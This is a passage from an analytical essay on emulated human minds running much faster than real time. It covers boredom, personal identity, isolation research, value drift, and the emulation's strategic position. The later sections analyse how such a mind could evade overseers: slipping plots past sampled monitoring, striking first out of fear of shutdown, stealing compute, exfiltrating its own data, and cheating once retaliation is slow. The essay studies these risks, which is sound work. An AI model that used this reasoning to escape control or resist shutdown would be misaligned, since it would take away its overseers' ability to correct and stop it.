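People who live very long might also keep their values but lose interest in them. Bernard Williams's *The Makropulos Case* (1973) makes the classic philosophical argument for this, using the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos takes an elixir of life and stays 42 for three hundred years. By the end she is a celebrated singer with unmatched technique, but she is bored, indifferent and cold. She refuses another dose and dies.

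Williams thought this would happen to anyone, and his argument is a dilemma. If your character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened to you. If your character changes, new things can come to matter, but it is unclear why you should look forward to them now, since they will matter to someone whose concerns have nothing to do with yours.

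Even an emulation that runs for only a few months could face this problem. According to Cody Gilmore, the philosopher Roy Sorensen has argued that the value of immortality depends on personal time, roughly the time shown on a traveller's own wristwatch. A wristwatch in a virtual world runs at the emulation's pace, so someone scanned at 42 and run at k = 1,000 would reach Elina's age in 110 days.

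For people outside the emulation, its coldness is more worrying than its boredom. Williams distinguished wants that we have only on the assumption that we'll be alive, such as wanting lunch, from those that give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to see a child grow up. If the second kind fades first, the person is left with centuries of skill and no particular reason to care what happens to anyone. A bored emulation might ask its owners to stop it, as Elina in effect does, or it might look for something to do.

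In *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer replied that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer. Other pleasures give you no reason to repeat them. If you climb a mountain to prove to yourself that you have overcome your fear of heights, you don't need to climb it again. Repeatable pleasures would pall if you had them without a break, but the desire for them returns after a suitable interval. Fischer saw no reason why a sensible mixture of them should ever stop being enjoyable.

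Fischer's reply seems right about people as they are, but it depends on processes that an emulation may not have. A meal is worth repeating because hunger returns as the stomach empties and hormone levels change. An emulation with a crude body could lose such repeatable pleasures even if its memories were intact. Forgetting also helps, because someone who has completely forgotten a novel can read it again as if it were new. An emulation that forgets like a person may therefore be better protected against tedium than one engineered to have perfect memory.

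A more modest reading of Williams still holds. Some people may have the temperament to enjoy living for many centuries, but none of us has good reason to count on being one of them. A project choosing whom to scan has no good way to identify such people either, because interviewing a cheerful fifty-year-old can't reveal how that person will feel at 500.

### Who is left at the end

Forgetting relieves boredom, but the philosopher David Lewis thought that a person who forgets enough does not survive. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), Lewis considers Methuselah, who in the Bible lives for 969 years. His memories, plans and traits fade so gradually that he changes little from one year to the next, but hardly any of them last over long stretches. Lewis picks 137 years, more or less arbitrarily, as the gap beyond which two stages of the life are too weakly connected to belong to one person. On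 this view, Methuselah at 20 and Methuselah at 200 are different people, although there was no day on which one replaced the other.

At k = 1,000, an emulation would live through 137 subjective years in 50 days. By Lewis's count, it would then be a different person.

Most philosophers who explain identity in psychological terms would disagree. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that the standard theory requires only an unbroken chain between the two ends of a life, not a direct connection. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Derek Parfit distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Direct connections hold between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between two expressions of the same lasting trait. Connectedness depends on how many of these connections there are and how strong they are, so it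 comes in degrees. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain with enough connections at each link, and Parfit defines it as all-or-nothing. A thousand-year-old emulation could therefore be continuous with the person who was scanned but barely connected to them.

Parfit adds that this matters even in lives shorter than Methuselah's. You are more weakly connected to yourself in old age than to yourself next year. He thinks it can't be irrational to care less about the later self for that reason, because what matters in survival comes in degrees, even though identity doesn't.

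Whether to call the old emulation the same person is partly a choice of words, but the loss of connectedness has practical effects either way. At a million times human speed, Roache's prisoner lives through 137 years in 72 minutes. If Lewis is right, the rest of the eight-and-a-half-hour sentence is served by people who did not commit the crime. Even on the standard theory, the warders are soon punishing someone who doesn't remember the crime and would not consider committing it. The loss of connectedness also affects promises. An emulation that promises on its first day to obey its overseers has formed an intention, and Parfit expects the link between an intention and the later act to weaken. Two calendar months later, the emulation may know of the promise only as we know of things our great-grandparents signed.

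The claim that speed leaves motives human could mean two things. It could mean that the emulation's motives remain ones that some human might have. The drives that motivate people most strongly make this fairly plausible, provided that the emulation is accurate and centuries of subjective time don't break it in some unforeseen way. It could also mean that the emulation keeps the motives of the particular person who was scanned. The evidence for this is thin even over fifty years, and there is none over five hundred.

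The argument for speed needs the second meaning, because it relies on outsiders trusting the fast emulation for the same reasons they trusted a particular person, presumably chosen with care from many candidates. If the emulation's motives merely stay within the human range, those reasons gradually stop applying, and the outsiders end up with a very experienced stranger. The stranger may well be kind, but nobody would give great power to a person picked at random just because most people are kind.

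Someone could answer that we accept this kind of change in ordinary life. Few people at sixty would want the opinions they held at sixteen, and we don't say that growing up has corrupted them. We seem to want each change to come from experience and reflection, so that the person can see the point of it. An emulation that only runs faster meets that standard, though a redesigned one might not. But a long series of changes that each seem reasonable at the time can lead to values that the original person would have found appalling. After a thousand subjective years, the emulation is in no position to judge the result, because it has come to approve of every step. The only person who could object is the one who was scanned a calendar year earlier.

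## Isolation from people who think more slowly

An emulation may come to approve of every change in itself. Its old friends might disapprove of some changes and could tell it so, but at k = 1,000, a one-minute remark from them would last almost 17 hours for the emulation.

### A conversation at two speeds

If a human colleague takes ten seconds to say a sentence, an emulation running at k = 1,000 experiences it as lasting 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. A one-hour meeting lasts 1,000 subjective hours, which is about six weeks without breaks for sleep. At k = 10, the sentence lasts 100 seconds and the meeting ten hours, which would be tiresome but bearable.

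| What the human does | Clock time | Subjective time at k = 10 | at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses before answering | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Says a sentence | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Attends a meeting | 1 hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks |
| Answers an email the next morning | 12 hours | 5 days | 1.4 years |
| Goes on holiday | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 38 years |

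The emulation wouldn't listen to human speech live, because a 200-hertz voice slowed a thousandfold drops to a fifth of a hertz, far too low to hear. A computer would record a ten-second sentence and play it back at the emulation's pace, so the emulation would do something else for 2.8 hours by its own clock and then listen for ten seconds. The computer would also slow down the emulation's reply for the human. For the emulation, the conversation would be much like exchanging letters, while the human would get instant answers that seemed to have been thought over for hours.

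If 42 people spoke to the emulation at once, around the clock, it would receive an hour of new speech every subjective day (86 seconds of clock time). But adding people wouldn't make any one conversation faster. If each human turn takes ten seconds, the emulation gets at most eight or nine replies per subjective day from any one person. A misunderstanding that human friends could sort out in a minute would take 17 subjective hours for the emulation.

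The emulation would also no longer go through the stages of life alongside other people. A parent scanned on a daughter's fifth birthday would wait a thousand subjective years for her sixth.

### Stimulation, company and correction

Isolation can mean a lack of stimulation, company or correction. Someone in an empty cell lacks things to see and do. A lighthouse keeper with a good library has stimulation but no company. A member of a close-knit sect has both, but may lack correction because they have lost touch with everyone who shared their old norms and would have told them when an idea was cruel or absurd.

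Hanson wrote in Extropy that an upload without some connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. But he thought that even crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for uploads to find life worth living and do useful work, such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

A virtual world running at the emulation's pace can supply stimulation, but company is harder because somebody has to compute the other people in it. *The Age of Em* predicts that intelligent characters in virtual worlds will usually be too expensive. That forecast looks dated now that chatbots write faster than people talk, although a chatbot would pass on whatever norms its developers gave it.

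Fellow emulations at the same speed can supply company. They can also correct each other, as long as their own norms stay put.

People outside can correct the emulation through written messages. It has plenty to read, since humanity writes far more in a second than anyone could read in the 17 minutes that second lasts for the emulation, but replies to its own questions are scarce. If a friend spends ten minutes on a thoughtful answer, it arrives a subjective week after the question, and by then the emulation may have already made the decision it was asking about.

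### What isolation does to people

Prisoners in solitary confinement lack stimulation, company and correction all at once. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, reviewed 13 studies of 382,440 prisoners, about 23 per cent of whom had been in solitary, usually for 22 to 24 hours a day. All the studies compared isolated prisoners with other prisoners, so the results show what isolation adds to imprisonment. In five pooled studies of 4,517 people, the isolated prisoners' psychiatric symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse, which means the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the others. One large study also found that people who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year.

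Some of the difference comes from who ends up in solitary. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of being isolated as punishment. They also describe a study of 134,188 inmates in New York's jails, in which those punished this way had about ten times the odds of self-harm. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, a Canadian study that followed isolated prisoners for up to two months found that they improved overall.

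Winter crews in Antarctica have work and company, but for months they see only the same few people. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve people at Concordia Station, which nobody can reach from mid-February to mid-November. The crew filled in questionnaires in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and each time they spent two weeks wearing sensors that recorded who was near whom. Over the winter, loneliness and conflict rose, cohesion fell, and people became more inclined to think the others were talking about them. The French and Italian members increasingly kept to their own nationality.

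Having company didn't protect this crew and may have contributed to its problems. Crew members tended to report more conflict and suspicion when they spent more time near others. Cantisani and colleagues suspect that close confinement is more harmful than isolation itself, though they stress that they studied only one crew. If they are right, emulations may have an advantage, since a virtual world can give everyone a house and a long beach.

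*The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, another study of Antarctic winters, found that the share of people who saw their team as at least moderately cohesive fell from 96 per cent in April to 58 per cent in September. The share reporting at least moderate personal conflict rose from 30 to 73 per cent. Yet scores on standard questionnaires for depression and stress hardly changed. People can apparently stay fairly well while their relations with each other get worse.

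The longest controlled study is Mars-500. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) followed six men who lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days, with delayed communication for most of that time. They could leave whenever they liked, but none did. One man often reported symptoms of depression and another developed insomnia, while two showed no disturbance. In weekly questionnaires, the men reported 8 conflicts with each other and 41 with mission control.

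Two of the Mars-500 crew also fell out of step with the others' sleep schedule. One man's body clock settled into a day of about 25 hours, 4 per cent slower than everyone else's, and another took long daytime naps. For a fifth of the mission, these two were asleep while the others were awake, or the reverse. The rest of the crew seldom named either of them among the people they talked to most, and Basner and colleagues think the mismatch was probably one reason. A 4 per cent difference is tiny compared with running a brain ten or a thousand times faster.

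### As far away as Mars

A radio message from Earth takes up to 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment*. An emulation running at k = 1,000 would experience a 20-minute delay if a person took 1.2 seconds to start answering a question, as many people do. Space agencies have studied delays like the one to Mars for years, and their experiments are the closest thing we have to conversation between minds running at different speeds.

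Short delays seem to be mostly a nuisance. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) taught beginners to stitch wounds by remote instruction, and randomly assigned some of them to a four-second delay. The delayed group's stitches were just as good, but they worked more slowly, although the gap in speed had narrowed by the fifth stitch. Their instructors also found the job more taxing. An emulation running at k = 10 would experience a human's 0.4-second hesitation as the same four-second wait.

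Longer delays change what people try to do. In *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions*, scientists advised explorers on a simulated Mars with one-way delays of 5 or 15 minutes. The advisers were more frantic at 5 minutes, when they felt better connected to the explorers and rushed to influence them. At 15 minutes, they had less chance of steering the work directly. An emulation running at k = 1,000 would experience outside delays of 0.3 and 0.9 seconds as 5 and 15 minutes.

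Crews may also stop asking mission control for things. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, studied SIRIUS-19, in which six people spent 120 days in the Moscow chambers on a simulated trip to the Moon. Messages took five minutes each way from day 11 to day 108. The crew and mission control had 320 phone conversations in the first ten days, before the delay began, and 34 in the last ten days, when they could phone again. The crew also came to mention fewer problems and make fewer requests. Meanwhile, its members grew closer at work, though not in their free time, and saw each other as more alike.

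Supolkina and colleagues call this "detachment" and report that it also appeared in Mars-500. The crew increasingly based its decisions on its own knowledge, values and goals, which sometimes left mission control without a clear idea of what was happening on board. Each side began to act on assumptions about the other, and trust declined.

The crew may also have called less because they needed less help. New crews have a lot of questions, and after four months they know how everything works. There was no comparison crew without a delay, so nobody can tell how much of the detachment the delay caused. An emulation would also have less reason to call as it learned its job.

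### Where the comparison breaks down

The people in these studies differ from a fast emulation in ways that affect how much harm to expect, including whether they chose to be isolated. Prisoners generally don't choose solitary confinement, and Luigi and colleagues excluded studies of those who had asked for it. The Mars-500 crew volunteered and passed a selection process. A person who agrees to a scan is more like the crew member. But if the owners later refuse to slow the emulation down or let it stop, the prison studies become the better guide.

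Crews also know when they are going home. An emulation working on an open-ended problem may have no set date for its isolation to end, and if it has one, humans who think more slowly will control it.

Whether the emulation is alone also makes a large difference. A single fast emulation with a good virtual world is roughly in the lighthouse keeper's position, which none of these studies covers. Crews have each other, and most have regular contact with home. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* reports that volunteers in NASA's 45-day HERA simulations had a private conference with their families every week. At k = 1,000, a subjective week lasts ten minutes, so to keep that schedule a relative would have to be free for a call every ten minutes, day and night.

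Unlike a difference in speed, delay in space also affects both sides equally. People on Earth and Mars wait the same time for each other's messages and age at the same rate. In October 2026, four volunteers left a simulated Mars habitat in Houston after 378 days without real-time calls to family and friends, as Loggins (2026) describes in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*. Their families had lived through the same 378 days. An emulation returning from a subjective year at k = 1,000 would find that its family had lived through less than nine hours, and might struggle to explain to them why it had changed.

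The studies are also short. Even the 520 days of Mars-500 would take only twelve and a half hours at k = 1,000, so no experiment covers the isolation a fast emulation would experience if it ran for longer than a day.

### Communities that share a speed

The obvious remedy for this isolation is to give the emulation companions who run at the same speed. Hanson expected this to happen for economic reasons. In Extropy, he predicted that the first uploads would gain little from running very fast, because most of their colleagues would be human and people learn most jobs by working alongside others. As uploads became more common, it would become more economical for communities to standardise on a faster speed.

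In *The Age of Em*, emulated people (ems) cluster at common speeds, each about eight times the one below. A sentence that takes ten seconds to say lasts about 80 seconds for a listener one speed up, so neighbouring groups can talk if they are patient. Cities may divide into districts by speed, and ems visit "other speed cultures" as an exotic holiday.

Fast companions also have to live close together. *The Age of Em* gives a limit of 15 kilometres for natural meetings at k = 1,000, on the principle that the signal delay should be shorter than a person's reaction time. Over a distance d, a signal takes 2d/c to go there and back, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Someone with a reaction time of r subjective seconds reacts in r/k seconds by the clock. The delay goes unnoticed if

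2d/c ≤ r/k, so d ≤ cr/(2k)

With r = 0.1 seconds and k = 1,000, d comes to 300,000 × 0.1 / 2,000 = 15 kilometres. The limit is 1,500 kilometres at k = 10 and 15 metres at k = 1,000,000. (Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which would bring 15 kilometres down to 10.)

People at k = 1,000 could still have many neighbours, because a circle with a radius of 15 kilometres covers about as much ground as Singapore. At a million times human speed, those neighbours would all have to fit into one building. Fast cities would also be remote from each other. At k = 1,000, a signal's round trip between two cities 6,000 kilometres apart would take 40 subjective seconds, even with an instant reply.

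### A sane community can still drift away

Companionship might keep a fast emulation sane and cheerful without keeping its values near ours. In the last section's model, a value v takes a random step of typical size σ each subjective year, and a fixed norm may pull it back. Suppose instead that N people live together and each is pulled towards the group's average. These pulls cancel out across the group, so nothing stops the average itself from drifting.

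If everyone's random steps are independent, they partly cancel too, and the average moves only σ/√N a year. Company would then greatly reduce random drift, since the average of a hundred people would move about 3σ in a thousand years, compared with 32σ for one person with no pull at all.

But communities also have fashions, crises and persuasive leaders, which move everyone in the same direction. If such shared events shift the whole group by a typical amount γ each year, the average drifts over T years by about

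√T × √(σ²/N + γ²)

With γ = 0.3σ, a hundred people drift 10σ in a thousand years and ten million drift 9.5σ, so a bigger community hardly reduces the drift. (The value of γ is invented, but any shared movement has this effect.) With a pull of 5 per cent a year, each person typically stays within about 3σ of the group's average, so they would see people much like themselves and conclude that their values were normal.

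At k = 1,000, a community of emulations would live through a thousand years of shared history in one calendar year. A thousand years ago, people in England spoke Old English, which hardly any English speaker today can read without studying it. Emulations would probably change less over the same span. Ideas and languages change partly because children replace their elders, but emulations needn't die, and some would remember how things used to be. They could also keep reading what humans write, though they would get only one year's worth of human culture for every thousand years of their own, and it might come to seem sparse and parochial.

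One author on the Effective Altruism Forum worries that an uploaded human who modified its own mind would be both very powerful and "disconnected from humanity". An upload that was only sped up would have less power, but it would still be both powerful and disconnected, because the same k produces the speed and the disconnection. A fast community that lost touch with ordinary morality could act on its views in ways a hermit usually can't, and its members might all agree that what they were doing was right.

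### Slowing down to meet people

Emulations could keep in touch by slowing to human speed for meetings. *The Age of Em* assumes that ems can change speed temporarily, so a kilo-em could drop to k = 1 for dinner with its sister. Both would experience the dinner at the same pace, and the em could speed up again afterwards.

The catch is how much clock time dinners take up. If an emulation spends a share s of its subjective time at k = 1 and the rest at k, its average speed is

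1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

This is the bottleneck formula again, with human company as the part that can't go faster.

| Time spent with humans | Average speed if otherwise at k = 10 | if otherwise at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour every subjective month | 9.9 | 420 |
| An hour every subjective week | 9.5 | 144 |
| An hour every subjective day | 7.3 | 23 |

At k = 10, an emulation can slow down to see ordinary people for an hour of each day it experiences and keep nearly three-quarters of its speed on average. At k = 1,000, the same habit reduces its average speed by about 98 per cent, and even an hour a month reduces it by more than half. Owners who paid for a thousandfold speed-up would have a strong reason to cut the visits, and the emulation might not object, since its fast friends would live through six weeks during each hour it spent away from them. The whole community could slow down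 together so that nobody missed anything, but everyone's work would stop for the length of the visit.

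## The strategic position of a much faster mind

An emulation running at k = 1,000 may behave differently even if it keeps up its dinners with its sister and still holds the values it had before the scan. It may have been honest partly because other people were watching, and those people may now take years of its subjective time to notice anything and respond.

### The same wants in a new situation

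A standard model from game theory shows how behaviour can change while wants stay fixed. Two traders deal with each other in round after round. If both are honest, each gets 3 per round. If both cheat, each gets 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5 that round, but the partner then cheats in every later round, so the cheat gets 1 per round from then on. Write δ for what a unit of next round's profit is worth to the trader today. Honesty pays if

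3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½.

Suppose a trader discounts the future by 5 per cent per subjective year. The discount factor δ then falls to a half when rounds are 14.2 subjective years apart. At human speed, the threat of retaliation would keep the trader honest even if the partner took 14 years to respond. At k = 1,000, the partner would have to respond within 5.2 days, although the trader's preferences are the same. Speed wouldn't change the behaviour of someone who wouldn't cheat anyway or who discounts by calendar time, but few people know how much their honesty depends on other people's reactions.

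A fast mind can also plan more between its opponents' moves. Say a rival firm takes a week to answer each move, and each month of planning has a 1 per cent chance of finding a winning reply. At k = 1,000, the fast mind has 230 subjective months in that week, and its chance of finding at least one winning reply is 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or 90 per cent. This overstates the value of planning, because someone who thinks for 19 years without new information will start repeating earlier thoughts, and no amount of thought corrects a wrong assumption about what the rival wants. The estimate is more realistic for chess or contract law, where the facts are available and the difficulty is working out their consequences.

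Speed also reduces the need for cooperation. An ambitious person with a dubious scheme usually needs a lawyer and an accountant, either of whom might refuse, resign or tell somebody. An emulation at k = 1,000 could complete a three-year law degree in 26 hours and do the legal work itself, so there would be one fewer person who could object.

### What a four-year lead buys

Salamon and Shulman start from an arms race, in which developers have a reason to drop safety for speed. They hope that a four-year lead at k = 1,000 would give 4,000 subjective years for safety work. Four years is the lead the United States had over the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Because emulations are more or less people, much of the safety infrastructure could be ready before the technology is.

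An emulation running at k times real time turns a lead of L calendar years into kL subjective years, but only while its rivals stay slow and k stays high. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulations could run at up to about five times real time with current connections between chips. The post assumes about 20,000 processors that must finish each step together, with each step covering 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The calculations alone take about 11 microseconds per step, which rules out k = 10, where the whole step must finish in 10 microseconds. At k = 5, a four-year lead is worth twenty subjective years, or half a career. The post also predicts that AI will match people before emulations arrive, in which case the project with the emulations may not be in the lead.

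Theft could also shorten the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligent AI, warns that capable states may steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that define it, despite strict security. An emulation is also a file, so a rival could steal one. If that happened after a month and the rival had comparable hardware, the lead would last 82 subjective years instead of 4,000.

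The leader may also want something other than safety. Within a month of its first nuclear test, the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. It did not use its four-year monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, so the precedent is mixed, but nobody spent those years mainly on making the bomb safe for the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the extreme outcome for AI as a "strategic monopoly", in which one state has complete control and decides its rivals' fate.

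Rivals who fear such a monopoly could use force to end the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that some leaders facing this prospect may turn to preventive action, and *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game in which the runners-up regularly went to war directly. Both concern AI, but the reasoning applies equally to a state that owned a very fast emulation. The emulation's speed would give limited protection. At k = 1,000, a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive would give it three subjective weeks' warning, but its data centre couldn't be moved in that time.

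A company with a shorter lead has less room for caution. A commenter in the discussion *Seq Rerun Emulations Go Foom* imagines a company whose nearest competitor is days behind. The leading company's chief executive spends the rest of the year's computing budget on running an emulation at 1,000 times speed for one hour, and gives it control of the company. The emulation starts with a video call to an investor, helped by software that reads facial expressions and by simulated drugs that would harm it in the long run. In this story, the company uses its lead to stay in front. It also almost immediately abandons the policy of changing only the emulation's speed, since the drugs alter the brain's chemistry.

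Speed gives a leader more time to pursue the goals they already had. Salamon and Shulman's scenario therefore depends on a leader who feels secure enough to spend that time on safety, and leaders rarely feel that secure in a race for supremacy.

### What outsiders can see and stop

At k = 1,000, an emulation experiences 2.7 years between a supervisor's daily checks. Most of the ways people restrain each other slow down similarly from its perspective. The clock times below are rough.

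| Outside check | Clock time | Subjective time at k = 5 | at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone decides to press the off switch and presses it | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| A guard arrives after an alarm | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 week |
| A supervisor makes a daily visit | 1 day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| A board meets each month | 30 days | 5 months | 82 years |
| A court reaches a verdict | 1 year | 5 years | 1,000 years |

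At a speedup of k = 5, existing institutions could probably keep up by meeting somewhat more often. At k = 1,000, only automatic checks are quick in the emulation's subjective time.

Software makes it possible to record everything an emulation does, but somebody has to watch the recordings. Salamon's talk compares an emulation system with the panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can look into any cell at any time, and suggests that owners could make behaviour more predictable than any institution has managed. An emulation running continuously at k = 1,000 produces 1,000 hours of recordings every hour, and watching them all at normal speed would take 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks.

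Ten people watching randomly chosen hours would see about one hour in 420. A plot that took a thousand visible hours would go unseen about 9 per cent of the time, since (1 − 1/420)¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.09, so the watching would be a decent deterrent to a plot that long. A plot that took fifty hours would go unseen 89 per cent of the time and would be over in three minutes of real time. The watchers would also have to recognise a plot, and the emulation might do all its plotting in thought.

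The owners could instead assign a second emulation, or an AI system, to monitor the first at the same speed. The monitor could keep up, but the owners would have to trust it, and it would be no easier for them to check than the first emulation.

An emulation might also act against its supervisors out of fear. Wanting to stay alive is a very human motive, and slower people control the power supply. Whether the fear would be reasonable depends on the plans for the run. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each calendar year that the owners will close the project. An emulation at k = 1,000 lives forty subjective years in 15 days, during which the risk of closure is 0.4 per cent. Few people of any age are as likely to survive their next forty years. But if the owners have paid for only an hour, or if the emulation expects Friday's review to go badly, the danger is specific and close, and the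 emulation may have years of subjective time to brood on it.

The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how two sides that would both prefer peace can still end up fighting, because each fears the other is about to strike first. A difference in speed makes this worse. The supervisors know they couldn't respond in time once the emulation had acted, so they have a reason to press the switch early, on weak evidence. The emulation can work this out, so it has a reason to act first.

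### Conflict and computer security

How suddenly much faster minds appear depends partly on whether the hardware or the neuroscience is ready first. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. If researchers can emulate a brain as soon as an affordable machine can run one, the first emulations will start near k = 1. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, k would then take about twenty years to reach 1,000. But if neuroscience lags while hardware improves for those twenty years, the first emulation might start at k = 1,000, before anyone had experience with a slower one.

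Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would increase the initial population of emulations. A large and varied first generation would presumably make it harder for any one emulation to dominate.

In their analysis, much of the remaining risk depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulations need more processing time to run faster or in greater numbers. If owners can enforce their rights to processing time, emulations have to pay for more of it, and the technology is comparatively safe. If processing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states.

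It would be easier to use stolen computers to run more copies of an emulation than to speed one up. A signal takes about 7.5 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometres through optical fibre and about 10 milliseconds to cross a living brain, so a mind spread across hacked machines that far apart could hardly think faster than a human. A well-equipped site among them might run a whole copy. To make an emulation much faster, the thief would have to take over a large data centre, whose owners would probably notice.

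Escape would also be slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the state of an emulated brain's synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes. Copying 4 petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about 89 hours, or ten subjective years for an emulation at k = 1,000. That gives human network administrators plenty of time to notice the transfer, which makes outgoing data one of the easier things for them to monitor.

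Whether developers should publish their methods also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think that openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean towards the first case and tentatively recommend open research and open-source software. Eckersley's remarks a year later give some reason to doubt that the computers will be secure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), he said that engineers could build computers that were encrypted at every level, but that in practice nobody did, because such systems are less convenient to work with. Processor makers have since added features that keep data encrypted in memory, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Developers competing with other projects would be tempted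 to choose convenience over the security that the case for openness depends on.

### Speed and political rule

A fast emulation might be given power because other people found its speed useful. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects managers to run fast so that they can coordinate more tasks and supervise more people. He also expects faster emulations to be richer, to hear news first and to coordinate more easily with one another in contests with slower ones. Speed would therefore mark rank, and because emulations would cluster at a few common speeds, each cluster would form a class.

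Strong central rule would also become more feasible. Rulers have always delegated because no one can read every report, and their delegates can cheat them or refuse orders. At k = 1,000, a ruler working eight hours per subjective day could personally spend ten minutes on each of 48,000 matters every calendar day. The ruler could also fill sensitive posts with copies of themselves.

*The Age of Em* describes a way for a ruler to reassure wary citizens without revealing secrets. The ruler and a citizen each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computation, where the ruler's copy explains its secret reasons. Only a single bit comes out, such as a yes or no from the citizen's copy, so the citizen learns whether they would have agreed with the reasons but not what they were. This might work well between emulations, but an ordinary human has no copy to send in.

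Voting is also a problem. *The Age of Em* finds that one vote per em works badly, as might be expected when a candidate can copy supporters before an election. It considers votes weighted by speed feasible, though they require intrusive monitoring. A thousand copies at k = 1 would then have as many votes as one em at k = 1,000, so copying gives no advantage. But people who can pay for more hardware would get more votes, and ten thousand people at k = 1,000 would outvote nine million at human speed.

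In the world Hanson describes, enormous numbers of emulations run at many speeds and compete fiercely, so even a fast ruler has fast rivals. Ordinary humans live comfortably at the margins. A single fast emulation among ordinary humans would have no rivals at its own speed, so Hanson's account is less reassuring about that case.

### Whether power corrupts

Gaining power may change what the emulation wants as well as its options. This would not contradict the proof that speed makes no difference. If people tend to care less about others once they have power over them, that tendency is part of how the brain works, and a faithful emulation will have it too.

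The most famous experiment on the subject, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is also one of the weakest. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners, and he stopped the two-week study after six days because the guards had become so cruel. Decades later, the researcher Thibault Le Texier found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards. When the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher set up a similar prison with the BBC in 2001, the guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners overthrew them.

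Many later experiments asked people to imagine having power, or to remember a time when they had it, rather than giving them any. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues object in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that imagining power may differ from having it, that the stakes were usually low or hypothetical, and that participants could often guess what the experimenters wanted.

Bendahan and colleagues therefore gave people real control over money. They appointed leaders to divide payouts between themselves and their followers, and varied how many followers and how many options each leader had. Leaders could enrich themselves, but every 5 units they took cost the followers 6. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers, and also when they had more options.

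Their model of what happens in a leader's mind is useful for thinking about speed. If x is how much the leader takes and n is the most that the group's norm allows, the leader's satisfaction is

L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

Here L is what the leader starts with, l is the gain from each unit taken, and c(p) is the discomfort of going one unit past the norm. Bendahan and colleagues assume that c(p) shrinks as power p grows. A leader breaks the norm once l exceeds c(p). Someone could therefore follow the norm for forty years because they never had enough power for c(p) to fall below l.

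A rival view is that power reveals the character a person already had. Bendahan and colleagues cite two studies in its favour. In one, power made people more self-interested if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were. In the other, the effect of power depended on whether people saw relationships as exchanges or as chances to look after each other. If this view is right, a project could solve much of the problem by choosing the right person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that an emulation will behave according to the original's personality and values, so the choice of whom to upload first is critical.

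The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues gives this view only partial support. In it, 240 participants endorsed norms for how a responsible leader should behave, then made repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. Mead and co-authors (2018) also note that not everyone misuses power, and they look to testosterone and a growing sense of entitlement to explain why. An emulation's testosterone would come from its simulated body, so the engineers would have to choose a level, and choosing one lower than the original person's would count as redesign.

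Research on how power affects people has a mixed replication record. A well-known 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in a powerful pose raised testosterone and made people take more risks. A 2015 repeat with 200 people found that the pose made them feel more powerful, but found no effect on testosterone or risk-taking. *When those who know do share* tested whether power makes people keep useful information to themselves. Across five experiments with 1,305 participants, including two large replications, power did not have this effect, but giving people a group goal made them share more.

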